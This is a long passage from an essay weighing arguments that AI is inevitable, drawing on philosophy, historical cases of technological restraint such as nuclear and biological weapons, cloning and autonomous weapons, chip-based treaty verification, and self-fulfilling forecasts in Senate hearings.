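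Inevitability alone does not justify urging others to build AI. Old age is inevitable too, and people may face it with courage, but few try to bring it on sooner. Patel pointed out that future humans would also be our offspring, yet we would worry about handing them power if we expected them to be Nazis. He wanted developers to give AIs good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on universal values, but he wanted any change to be voluntary. It is difficult to see how succession could be both voluntary and inevitable, since people who are free to refuse it might do so.

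### The idle argument

Barnett and colleagues' position is the most puzzling, because they say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". If that is so, an engineer who wants advanced AI has no apparent reason to help build it.

Ancient philosophers called this kind of reasoning the idle argument. In Cicero's *On Fate*, written in 44 BC, it is the fatalist's excuse for not calling a doctor. The Stoic Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument because he thought some events are fated together. Even if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he must still sleep with a woman to have him. In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover because she calls the doctor.

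Chrysippus's answer works for AI if "inevitable" means that people will certainly choose to build it. The engineers' work is then part of how AI comes about, and the recruitment notice may be part of why they do the work. But anyone who uses "inevitable" this way can no longer claim that choices make no difference. The answer also does not help a particular engineer decide whether to apply, because AI needs only somebody to write the code, whereas Oedipus could not have had a different father.

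Drago compares Mechanize's founders with Karl Marx and John Calvin. Marx thought the workers' revolution was a law of history, yet he wrote a pamphlet calling for one. Calvin preached constantly, even though he taught that God had already decided whom to save. Drago says Calvin "behaved like he was wrong", and that people who really believe their cause is inevitable don't need to work for it.

This overlooks the answers that Calvin and Marx gave. Calvin believed that God used preaching to bring the chosen to faith, which is much the same as Chrysippus's answer. Marx wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society cannot leap over the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs".

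### A fixed destination and a movable date

Mechanize's founders give an answer like Marx's. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. They expect automation to produce cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people alive today, so they see a reason to hasten it even if it is inevitable.

The optimists' best reply is that AI is inevitable but people can make it arrive sooner. Urging others to build it is then consistent with calling it inevitable, and the effort is worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths.

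But if people can bring the date forward, they can also delay it, so a pessimist could work towards delay. Suppose that a year's delay would let researchers make the machines safer. The 30 million lives lost through the delay would be roughly 0.4 per cent of the 8 billion or so people alive. The delay would save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

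That sum includes only people alive now. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom also counted people who might live in the distant future. He concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

This arithmetic doesn't show that a delay would make AI safer. Researchers might waste the year, or a less careful company might catch up. The optimist and the pessimist can agree that AI is inevitable and still disagree about whether a delay would make it safer, so determinism cannot settle their dispute.

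Extra time could also help people with milder fears, such as losing their wages. Drago quotes Barnett's estimate from earlier in 2025 that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Drago asks how people without wages would pay for expensive life-extending treatments. Mechanize's founders reply that governments already redistribute income on a huge scale, and that the wealth from automation would be widely shared. They may be right, but voters would have more power to insist on sharing that wealth while employers still needed them.

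### "If I don't, somebody else will"

An engineer who has doubts about advanced AI may take a job building it, reasoning that somebody else would do the work anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons.

Glover also considered cases in which each person's contribution is tiny. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one bowl of 100 beans. The bandits then have moral doubts, so the following week each takes one bean from every bowl. No single bandit now makes a difference that any villager would notice, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that we should hold each bandit to have done a share of the harm, even when that share is too small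 to perceive.

The same reasoning applies to the timing of AI. Suppose that 10,000 equally useful engineers could build an AI in ten years that would save 30 million lives a year. If one of them drops out and nobody replaces her, the work takes about nine hours longer, and about 30,000 people die who would have been saved. A recruiter therefore cannot consistently tell her both that her work would save many people and that it makes no difference whether she does it. If the AI were going to kill people instead, her share of the harm could be just as large.

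A replacement would reduce this effect but might not remove it. An engineer who takes her place leaves his old job empty, so the field is still one person short unless somebody joins from outside. Drago argues that AI talent is scarce, and reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, then reportedly added half a billion when he refused. Companies do not make such offers to people they can easily replace, but very few engineers receive them.

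Even if a technology's arrival date stayed the same, a person's decision could affect who builds it first. Kevin Kelly's Technium essay *Progression of the Inevitable* describes the historian Spencer Weart's research on six teams that worked on nuclear energy in secret during the Second World War. All six independently found a formula for calculating what a chain reaction needs. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those two produced the bomb. Kelly thinks that somebody was bound to find the formula, but that what each country did with it was not inevitable and mattered far more.

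Some AI developers say that a careful company should lead because the technology is coming anyway. This argument assumes that the company's involvement makes a difference, so it is not really an argument that one developer's choice changes nothing. It is only as strong as the evidence that the company is more careful than its rivals and that its presence does not make them hurry.

Who does the work can also affect safety. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes biological weapons but could get a job developing them. If he turns it down, someone more eager will take it and work faster. An AI engineer in George's position might do some good by joining a company and insisting on proper tests, but she might also do harm by lending her skill and reputation to a reckless project. To decide, she would need to know about the company and whoever would replace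 her, and she can't learn about either from the claim that AI is inevitable.

Someone who helps to build a machine could still be responsible for her part in it even if the same company would have released the same machine on the same day without her. A getaway driver is guilty of taking part in a robbery even if the gang had another driver waiting. Drago likens "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders". Rotblat's departure from the project did not stop the atomic bomb, but it meant that he did not help to finish it.

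Glover discussed a similar thought from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that a person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to let them in through himself. Glover was wary of this principle because people could use it to avoid guilt at other people's expense. George might do that by refusing the job. A person can therefore be responsible for what they build and still sometimes have good reason to build it, but the fact that someone else was available to build it is not a good enough reason.

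Mechanize's founders think full automation would be good, so they do not need the no-difference argument to justify their own work. The argument is more useful for recruiting people who suspect full automation would be bad.

### Danaher's modest optimism

The philosopher John Danaher defends a kind of optimism that avoids the puzzle. In *Techno-Optimism*, he defines techno-optimism as the belief that good outweighs bad, or will one day, with important help from technology. A fatalist could hold this view, but Danaher thinks nobody can predict technology with much confidence more than a few years ahead, so a firm belief that it will save us amounts to faith. He says the same uncertainty undermines confident pessimism.

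He argues instead that it is reasonable to believe technology could help the good to prevail, and that whether it does depends to a meaningful extent on what people do together. In his view, people who believe they can succeed are more likely to act in ways that lead to success, so they should cultivate that belief and act on it.

The third claim is the most doubtful. Danaher cites studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer tended to do better if they believed they could influence events, perhaps because they were less stressed and took better care of themselves. Findings about individual patients' health are weak evidence about how a civilisation handles its technology. Confidence can also make people careless, and Danaher himself warns against assuming that everything will be fine and doing nothing.

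Danaher pays more attention than Andreessen to how societies choose among ideas. Markets select ideas that make money, democracies select ideas that please the majority, and scientific institutions select ideas that other researchers can test. These ideas may often be good, but none of these methods selects specifically for ideas that help good prevail. Danaher therefore wants people to build institutions with better incentives, whereas Andreessen mostly wants regulators to interfere less.

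Urging people to act makes sense in Danaher's view, because he thinks the outcome depends on them. But his optimism does not imply that they should build AI faster. Yudkowsky and Soares could probably accept all four of his claims, since they also believe that technology could bring a very good future if people first agree not to build a superintelligence they cannot control.

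## Have societies held back technologies that offered a large advantage?

An agreement not to build superintelligence would require governments and companies to give up a machine many of them expect to make them rich and powerful. Barnett and colleagues doubt people can do this. They accept that a society can restrain a technology if an alternative works about as well for nearly the same price, or if its benefits would take a long time to arrive. But when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", they think people may delay or regulate it but will not give it up.

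Drago points out that this is narrower than their opening claim that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right. It is also a large concession, because many people who want to restrain AI would be satisfied with a delay of a few decades.

### The substitutes test

Barnett and colleagues think two famous examples of restraint, nuclear power and human cloning, are weak evidence that societies can hold back a technology that offers a large advantage. Nuclear power, they say, had good substitutes in coal and gas. They admit that human cloning looks like "a genuine counterexample", but argue that even a perfected technique would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, and that cloning has been feasible for only about a generation. They think the real test is a technology with no substitute, and they cite four that people failed to stop: the printing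 press, industrial machinery, encryption and nuclear weapons.

In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Catholic monarchs tried to control printing with licences and censorship, and Protestantism spread anyway. But these rulers used presses themselves and objected only to some publications. They also had some success, since Spain stayed overwhelmingly Catholic. The Ottoman Empire is harder for a determinist to explain. Its Jewish and Christian minorities printed books, but its Muslims printed almost nothing in Arabic script until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether the sultans prevented such printing or few readers wanted printed books.

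Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the late eighteenth century and kept restrictions in place until 1843. Smugglers still took designs abroad. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, memorized the details of the machinery, emigrated in 1789, and soon had a spinning mill running in Rhode Island. But Britain was trying to keep a useful technology to itself, so foreigners stood to gain from breaking the ban and had no reason to enforce it. Governments would have different incentives if a ban covered something they all feared.

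In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let its agents listen in on encrypted calls. Both efforts collapsed within a few years. The government spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose encryption program had spread across the internet, and then dropped the case without charging him. His program fit on a floppy disk, and anyone could copy it. A trained AI model is also a file that people can copy, but training the most advanced models takes an enormous number of chips.

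Drago's main complaint is that nobody could refute the test, because Barnett and colleagues can call a technology's advantage decisive whenever people adopt it and not decisive whenever they don't. Estimating the advantage before looking at what happened would solve this problem. Drago adds that people can create substitutes. Governments subsidised wind and solar power when it was much more expensive than coal, and it now competes on cost.

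### Collecting the counterexamples

Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, held back from it, or abandoned it after developing it. They include decisions by a single government or company, agreements among several, and restraint imposed by outsiders. He rates how strong the restraint was and how relevant it is to advanced AI, though he calls the ratings subjective and says many cases need much more research.

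He described some of them in a 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, a legal forum. Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. The Soviet leadership cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet.

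The cases on the list have very different causes. Teller's bomb would have been far bigger than any target required, while OGAS threatened only rival ministries. Maas includes the electric car, which he says held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then lost it because drivers thought petrol cars more masculine. Poor batteries seem a likelier reason. Such cases are evidence against the view that technologies appear as soon as they are possible, but they don't show whether people can deliberately hold back a technology they badly want.

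Maas himself is cautious about AI. He notes that people more easily abandoned technologies that took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and made no profit along the way. AI companies, by contrast, have something to sell at every stage of development.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, is more hopeful. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that people had slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including genetically modified food, fracking and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also points to penicillin, which was developed slowly even though nobody was trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed what the mould did to bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to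 turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace guesses that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

Her colleagues later adopted a stricter rule for AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects only cases where somebody might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it because of downsides for others, such as ethical concerns or risks to distant people. Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three such cases. The estimates in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* are rough, each spanning a factor of ten.

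| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoengineering, such as cooling the Earth with particles in the upper atmosphere | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, and governments imposed bans or costly safety rules |
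| Challenge trials, which would have infected volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines sooner | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards expected blame for harm but little credit for speed |

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, says the biggest reason to doubt that these sums were a strong temptation is that it is unclear who could have collected the money. A cooler planet would benefit everybody, whoever paid for it, and a drug company might not have earned much more by releasing its vaccine a month early. He expects the profits from AI to be easier to capture than those from nuclear power or geoengineering.

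Korzekwa also found that restraint can reinforce itself. Until about 1970, nuclear power stations became cheaper as companies built more of them. Then opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high prices put off more buyers. But restraint by custom can break down quickly. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a paper on geoengineering, and within two years the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold.

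### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Barnett and colleagues stress that many countries developed nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them. But they also say the bomb offers a unique and overwhelming advantage, so it is surprising how many countries could have built one and didn't. A determinist might answer that West Germany and Japan had American protection as a substitute. That is partly true, but if an alliance can substitute for a weapon, diplomats can create substitutes.

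Breaches were fairly easy to detect because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large plant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. Inspectors still didn't discover a secret Iraqi programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

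Powerful states did most of the enforcement. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for defence, to stop their nuclear weapons work. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

Restraint on nuclear weapons has lasted for more than half a century, but it only limits which countries have them. The nine that do still hold about 12,000 warheads. Korzekwa raises the concern that partial restraint may not be enough for AI. Halving the number of nuclear power stations roughly halves the risk, but if a single AI system could endanger everyone, controls that worked as well as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

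### Biological weapons

Governments agreed to give up biological weapons entirely. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, the decision that Joy took as his model, and the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. Nixon gave up little military advantage, because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies.

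The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. From about 1973 much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

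One of the two strongest military powers had therefore broken the treaty for well over a decade, and a large fatal accident had not been enough to expose the violation. The convention has no inspectors, and if it had, they would have faced Joy's problem of telling medical work from weapons work. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets.

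No state is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since the Second World War, so states have been much better at refraining from using them than from developing them. This doesn't do much to reassure people who fear superintelligence, because they think it could cause harm while still in the laboratory. If they are right, a secret programme the size of Biopreparat would be enough to defeat a ban.

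### Cloned people and edited babies

In 1996 researchers near Edinburgh produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, and the announcement the following year led many people to expect a cloned human soon. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf reviews issues of *Wired* from those years. Richard Seed, a physicist who wanted to clone people, wrote in the magazine in 1998, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." On its February 2001 cover, *Wired* declared that someone would clone a human within the next 12 months. Nobody has yet publicly presented a cloned person.

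Karpf thinks these writers imagined science as the work of daring individuals. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. To clone a person in secret, a whole university team would have had to deceive its ethics board and risk being fired for something that would probably fail. President Clinton had cut off federal money, and private investors seldom pay for research when they can't estimate the odds of success.

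Technical difficulty probably mattered as well. Chinese scientists did not announce the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method until 2018, and they got two live births from 21 surrogate mothers. Human cloning also offered little advantage. A clone might console a grieving parent or appeal to a rich person's vanity, but it would not make any country richer for a long time. This is what Barnett and colleagues would expect.

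Law is only part of what has held back human cloning. The United Nations adopted a declaration against it in 2005 by 84 votes to 34, but the declaration was not binding, and the US Congress has never passed a national ban. Most of the enforcement has come from universities, funders and medical regulators. They would all find a breach hard to detect, because a cloned baby would look like any other.

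The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did break the similar taboo on heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 he revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. People found out because he wanted the credit, so the case is weak evidence of how easily they would have caught someone who kept quiet.

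Grace finds it remarkable that countries have mostly left human genetic engineering alone without any explicit agreement, since it could make them more competitive. But a government that started tomorrow would wait at least twenty years for the first genetically enhanced people to begin work as engineers. Parents who carry a serious genetic disease can also often avoid passing it on by screening embryos instead of editing them.

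### Autonomous weapons

Weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision are a harder test of restraint, because an army could benefit from them at once. A drone that needs no radio link to a pilot keeps flying when the enemy jams radio signals, and one officer can send out hundreds.

Countries have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text defining these weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026 on binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

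The negotiations did not begin. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In November seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations, and a clear majority supported a binding agreement by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By 3.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, delegates had weakened the text, replacing the word with "elaborate" and removing the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives much the same account of the result, which was two more years of discussion and no commitment to binding rules.

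Most governments seem to want limits on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a large majority in favor in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The opposition comes from countries developing the weapons, chiefly Russia and the United States, as Barnett and colleagues would predict.

Even a treaty that every country signed would be hard to police. The same drone may be able to attack with or without a human decision, depending on its software, so inspectors could not learn how drones would operate in battle by counting them. Restraint so far has been voluntary and may already be fading. According to activists cited by ABC News, armies have used drones that strike independently in a few instances but have not deployed them widely, while Deen says their deployment in current wars is growing.

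Campaigners can point to some past successes. In 1995 members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before armies had adopted them. When they could not agree to ban landmines, other governments wrote a separate treaty in 1997, and more than 160 countries joined. Løvold thinks supporters of rules on autonomous weapons will also have to work outside the convention. But Russia, China and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw after years of membership because they feared a Russian attack and thought they might need landmines.

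### Weighing the record

It is hard to work out from history how often restraint succeeds, because evidence is missing. People are more likely to remember weapons that armies used than designs that somebody sketched and put away. Maas, writing as criticalmaas, compares this to the Kushan towers near modern Peshawar, wooden structures that stood 400 to 700 feet high in the second century and burned down completely after repeated lightning strikes. Plans for an abandoned technology can disappear just as thoroughly, especially if they were secret.

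Secrecy can also make restraint look more successful than it is. Until 1989, most people would have counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons. Maas and AI Impacts searched for cases of restraint, so we can't use their collections to estimate how often it fails. To do that, somebody would have to list the technologies that people were seriously trying to stop in, say, 1950, and find out what happened to each.

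The other difficulty is that a determinist can always answer "not yet", as with human cloning. But the longer a feasible technology goes unused, the weaker the pressure to use it is likely to be. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody uses a feasible technology, the chance that nobody does so for 30 years is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If the yearly chance is 2 per cent, it is about 55 per cent. Nearly 30 years without a known human clone is therefore strong evidence against strong pressure, but hardly any evidence against weak pressure. If human cloning became feasible only in 2018, when scientists announced the cloned monkeys, the wait has been about eight years, and even a 10 per cent yearly chance would leave a 43 per cent chance of no clone.

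In these cases, restraint worked best where the advantage was slow to appear or doubtful, or where powerful states were prepared to enforce the restraint. Advanced AI does not meet the first condition because it is already profitable. Korzekwa notes that many researchers have built careers on it, so a taboo like the early one on geoengineering would come too late.

Grace questions whether superintelligence offers an advantage at all. If it would probably destroy whoever switched it on, it would be worse than useless, and nobody would need a treaty to prevent it. We therefore cannot use the substitutes test to judge whether people could give up superintelligence until we know what it would do. But today's AI clearly has commercial value, and the companies that profit from it are also learning how to build stronger systems. If some of them do not believe superintelligence is dangerous, a ban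 would need inspectors.

### Chips and uranium

Inspectors can search for what people need to carry out an idea, though not for the idea itself. For a nuclear bomb, they can look for plutonium and enriched uranium. For a leading AI model, the nearest equivalent is a large number of advanced chips.

| | Bomb material | Advanced AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount needed | About 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, by the inspectors' rule of thumb | Tens of thousands of chips or more to train a leading model |
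| Where it comes from | A little over a dozen countries can enrich uranium | Mostly one Taiwanese company, TSMC, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes |
| Peaceful use | Most power stations use uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb | The same chips can serve a chatbot or train a dangerous model |
| Useful life | Thousands of years for plutonium | Several years, before they fail or fall behind newer chips |
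| Copying the product | Every new bomb needs more material | Anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy it |

In some ways chips are the easier of the two to control. So few factories can make them that a handful of governments could cut off the supply, and old stocks would soon lose much of their value. A large data centre is also difficult to hide, because it can use as much electricity as a city.

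*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, would gather most AI chips, and every cluster above a small size, into declared facilities. Inspectors could then monitor what the chips were doing or confirm that they were switched off. According to the notes, intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. The notes describe gathering and monitoring the chips as the only feasible approach at present short of destroying them, because existing chips have few built-in security features.

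*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting chips by their unique identifiers as highly feasible within a year, and joint monitoring of data centre gates as highly feasible within two years. American inspectors began monitoring the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk in a similar way in 1988.

Inspectors could count chips without learning what the chips are computing. Korzekwa observes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would need to see what the chips are running, which companies and armies would be reluctant to allow.

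The number of chips needed for a given model is also likely to fall as methods and hardware improve. If it halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, and inspectors would have to find something the size of a cupboard instead of a data centre. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen comparably.

*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all agreed that they should. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, researchers are publishing ways to train models across scattered sites, and companies are racing to automate AI research. Nobody knows how far chips can spread before control becomes impossible. If governments wait for clearer evidence of a threat, they may no longer know where the chips are by the time they get it.

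Controlling the chips could therefore delay AI by years, but probably not by centuries, unless governments also restricted research into more efficient methods. Those restrictions would be much harder to enforce, as the American government found when it tried to control encryption.

Governments would also have to agree on the terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead, which was one problem with the Baruch Plan. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips and already deny many of them to China. Chinese leaders might accept inspectors who counted every country's chips the same way, but they would have little reason to help enforce a system that kept China permanently behind.

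## Does calling AI inevitable help to make it so?

A government that thinks nobody can stop AI has little reason to start counting AI chips. The belief that restraint is impossible could therefore come true partly because people hold it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The sociologist Robert Merton named this kind of belief in a 1948 essay, "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". His main example is a sound bank whose customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, the bank can't turn its loans into cash fast enough, and it fails. Merton used the term only for beliefs that are false to begin with. Anyone who accuses the AI industry of a self-fulfilling prophecy must therefore show that AI was not going to arrive anyway, because if it was, the industry has made a correct forecast.

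A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", and Brown and Duguid, in their reply to Joy, wrote of "self-unfulfilling prophecies". Malthus expected population growth to end in starvation, and H. G. Wells expected technology to crush society. Brown and Duguid argued that both men helped prevent the futures they were certain of, because people who are warned can act. Brown and Duguid thought Joy was useful in the same way.

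Malthus is a poor example of a warning that helped to prevent what it predicted. Europeans avoided mass starvation largely because of fertiliser, railways and American grain, and few farmers can have bought fertiliser because they had read Malthus. The Y2K bug, which Brown and Duguid mention only in passing, is a better example. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. But it is hard to tell how much the warnings achieved, because countries that did much less also had few failures.

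### Moore's law as a timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips was doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, taking the number from about 64 to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years.

Chip makers began using this forecast as a plan. A new generation of chips needs machines that print finer lines, purer chemicals, new design software and new test equipment, all at about the same time. A company that finishes its printing machine two years before the chemicals are ready has spent its money too soon, but if it finishes two years late, it loses its customers. From 1992 the American industry association drew up a roadmap listing the size of the components in each coming generation, the year they were due, and the problems nobody yet knew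 how to solve. International editions followed until 2016.

Suppliers planned their research around the roadmap's dates, so the forecast came true partly because everyone had prepared for it. Moore said in the 1990s that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. The roadmap also seems to have sped up development. Early editions allowed about three years for each generation, but companies trying to beat the published dates cut this to about two.

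Belief in a shared timetable could persuade chip companies to pay researchers, but it couldn't guarantee that the researchers would succeed. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling the number of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Intel planned to introduce one generation of chips around 2016 but did not produce it in large numbers until 2019.

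An industry can also plan for a future that doesn't happen. In the 1960s Boeing expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance passenger travel, so it designed the 747 to be easy to convert for freight. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and people were still flying on 747s fifty years later.

AI companies have the same difficulty as the chip suppliers because they must order chips and electricity years before they know which models will use them. Confident forecasts help the companies justify these orders, which then make the forecasts more likely to come true.

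### Getting there first

Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI puts companies and states under great pressure to build it first. They write that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task, does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They think admitting how uncertain the forecasts are would give governments more room to decide.

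This pressure comes from the beliefs that AGI would be enormously valuable and that somebody will build it anyway. People who hold only the first belief might still agree to a joint ban if they also feared AGI, but people who hold both see no point in one. In the earlier example of two rivals, where racing carried a 20 per cent risk of disaster, each did better to hold back if it thought the other was more than 31 per cent likely to hold back. Suppose that talk of inevitability lowers both rivals' estimates of that likelihood from 50 to 20 per cent. Both will now race, even though the technology and the risk of disaster are the same as before.

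Something like this happened when OpenAI began. In a May 2015 email, later made public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They launched OpenAI that December, and seven years later its chatbot, ChatGPT, set off the boom in AI investment.

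The email is good evidence that belief in inevitability added a competitor and probably brought advanced AI forward. It is much weaker evidence that there would have been no advanced AI without that belief, since Google was already working on it.

Pessimism about AI's prospects, by contrast, has held back research. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's research council that AI had failed to fulfil its larger promises, and the country ended support for AI research at all but a few universities. The field languished there for about ten years. Researchers elsewhere carried on, so the report mainly affected where the work was done.

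### Witnesses and senators

In politics, talk of inevitability could make itself true by persuading people to give up. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) warned that "if everyone thinks technological trends are inescapable, they probably will become so." It said that people who ought to help decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology might see no reason to fight the inevitable.

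One of the article's examples was a *Forbes* report on electronic tracking that raised concerns about a surveillance state and then concluded, "Let the chips fall where they may." The European Union chose to pass a data protection law instead. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) notes that in 2024 Meta let only people in the European Union, where that law protected them, refuse to have their data used to train its AI model.

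Leach mainly studies six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The recordings contain 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, though Leach elsewhere counts 16 participants, ten of them from industry. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony, most of them about three lines long, into themes. Industry witnesses often said that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies needed to build it to promote American values, and senators took up all three ideas.

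William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" because algorithms were widely published and anyone could send software around the world at the press of a button. His reasoning applied to published software but not to the chips that Nvidia sells.

Altman contrasted two approaches for the senators: giving people time to come to grips with the technology, or building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once". He never said outright that AI was inevitable, but Leach objects that this contrast leaves people to choose only when and how companies release AI, as if its existence were already settled.

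At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, discussed a pause. Two of that day's witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. "I don't think it's going to happen," Blumenthal said, and he compared AI to a gold rush with hardly anyone to enforce the law. Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability kept Blumenthal from considering laws that would slow or meaningfully shape AI's development.

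This conclusion goes too far. Blumenthal dismissed a pause as unrealistic, but he presumably wanted regulation, since he complained that the gold rush had no sheriff. Less than two months later, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced models. Altman had also suggested licensing at the first hearing.

The hearings also don't show that senators got the idea of inevitability from the industry. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle" at the first hearing, before Dally used the same metaphor at the third. *Resisting technological inevitability*, a study of Google's delivery drones, describes how governments and communities hear and retell such stories, but by 2023 a senator could have heard almost anywhere that AI was inevitable.

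Leach is more persuasive in pointing out that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as unstoppable, yet so fragile that strict regulation might stunt it. The witnesses could reply that AI will arrive regardless but the United States might lose its lead, which is Vinge's argument that somebody else will get there first. In that case they should say that American leadership is at stake, because a senator who hears that AI itself is inevitable may not think of asking other countries to stop too.

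### What experiments have found

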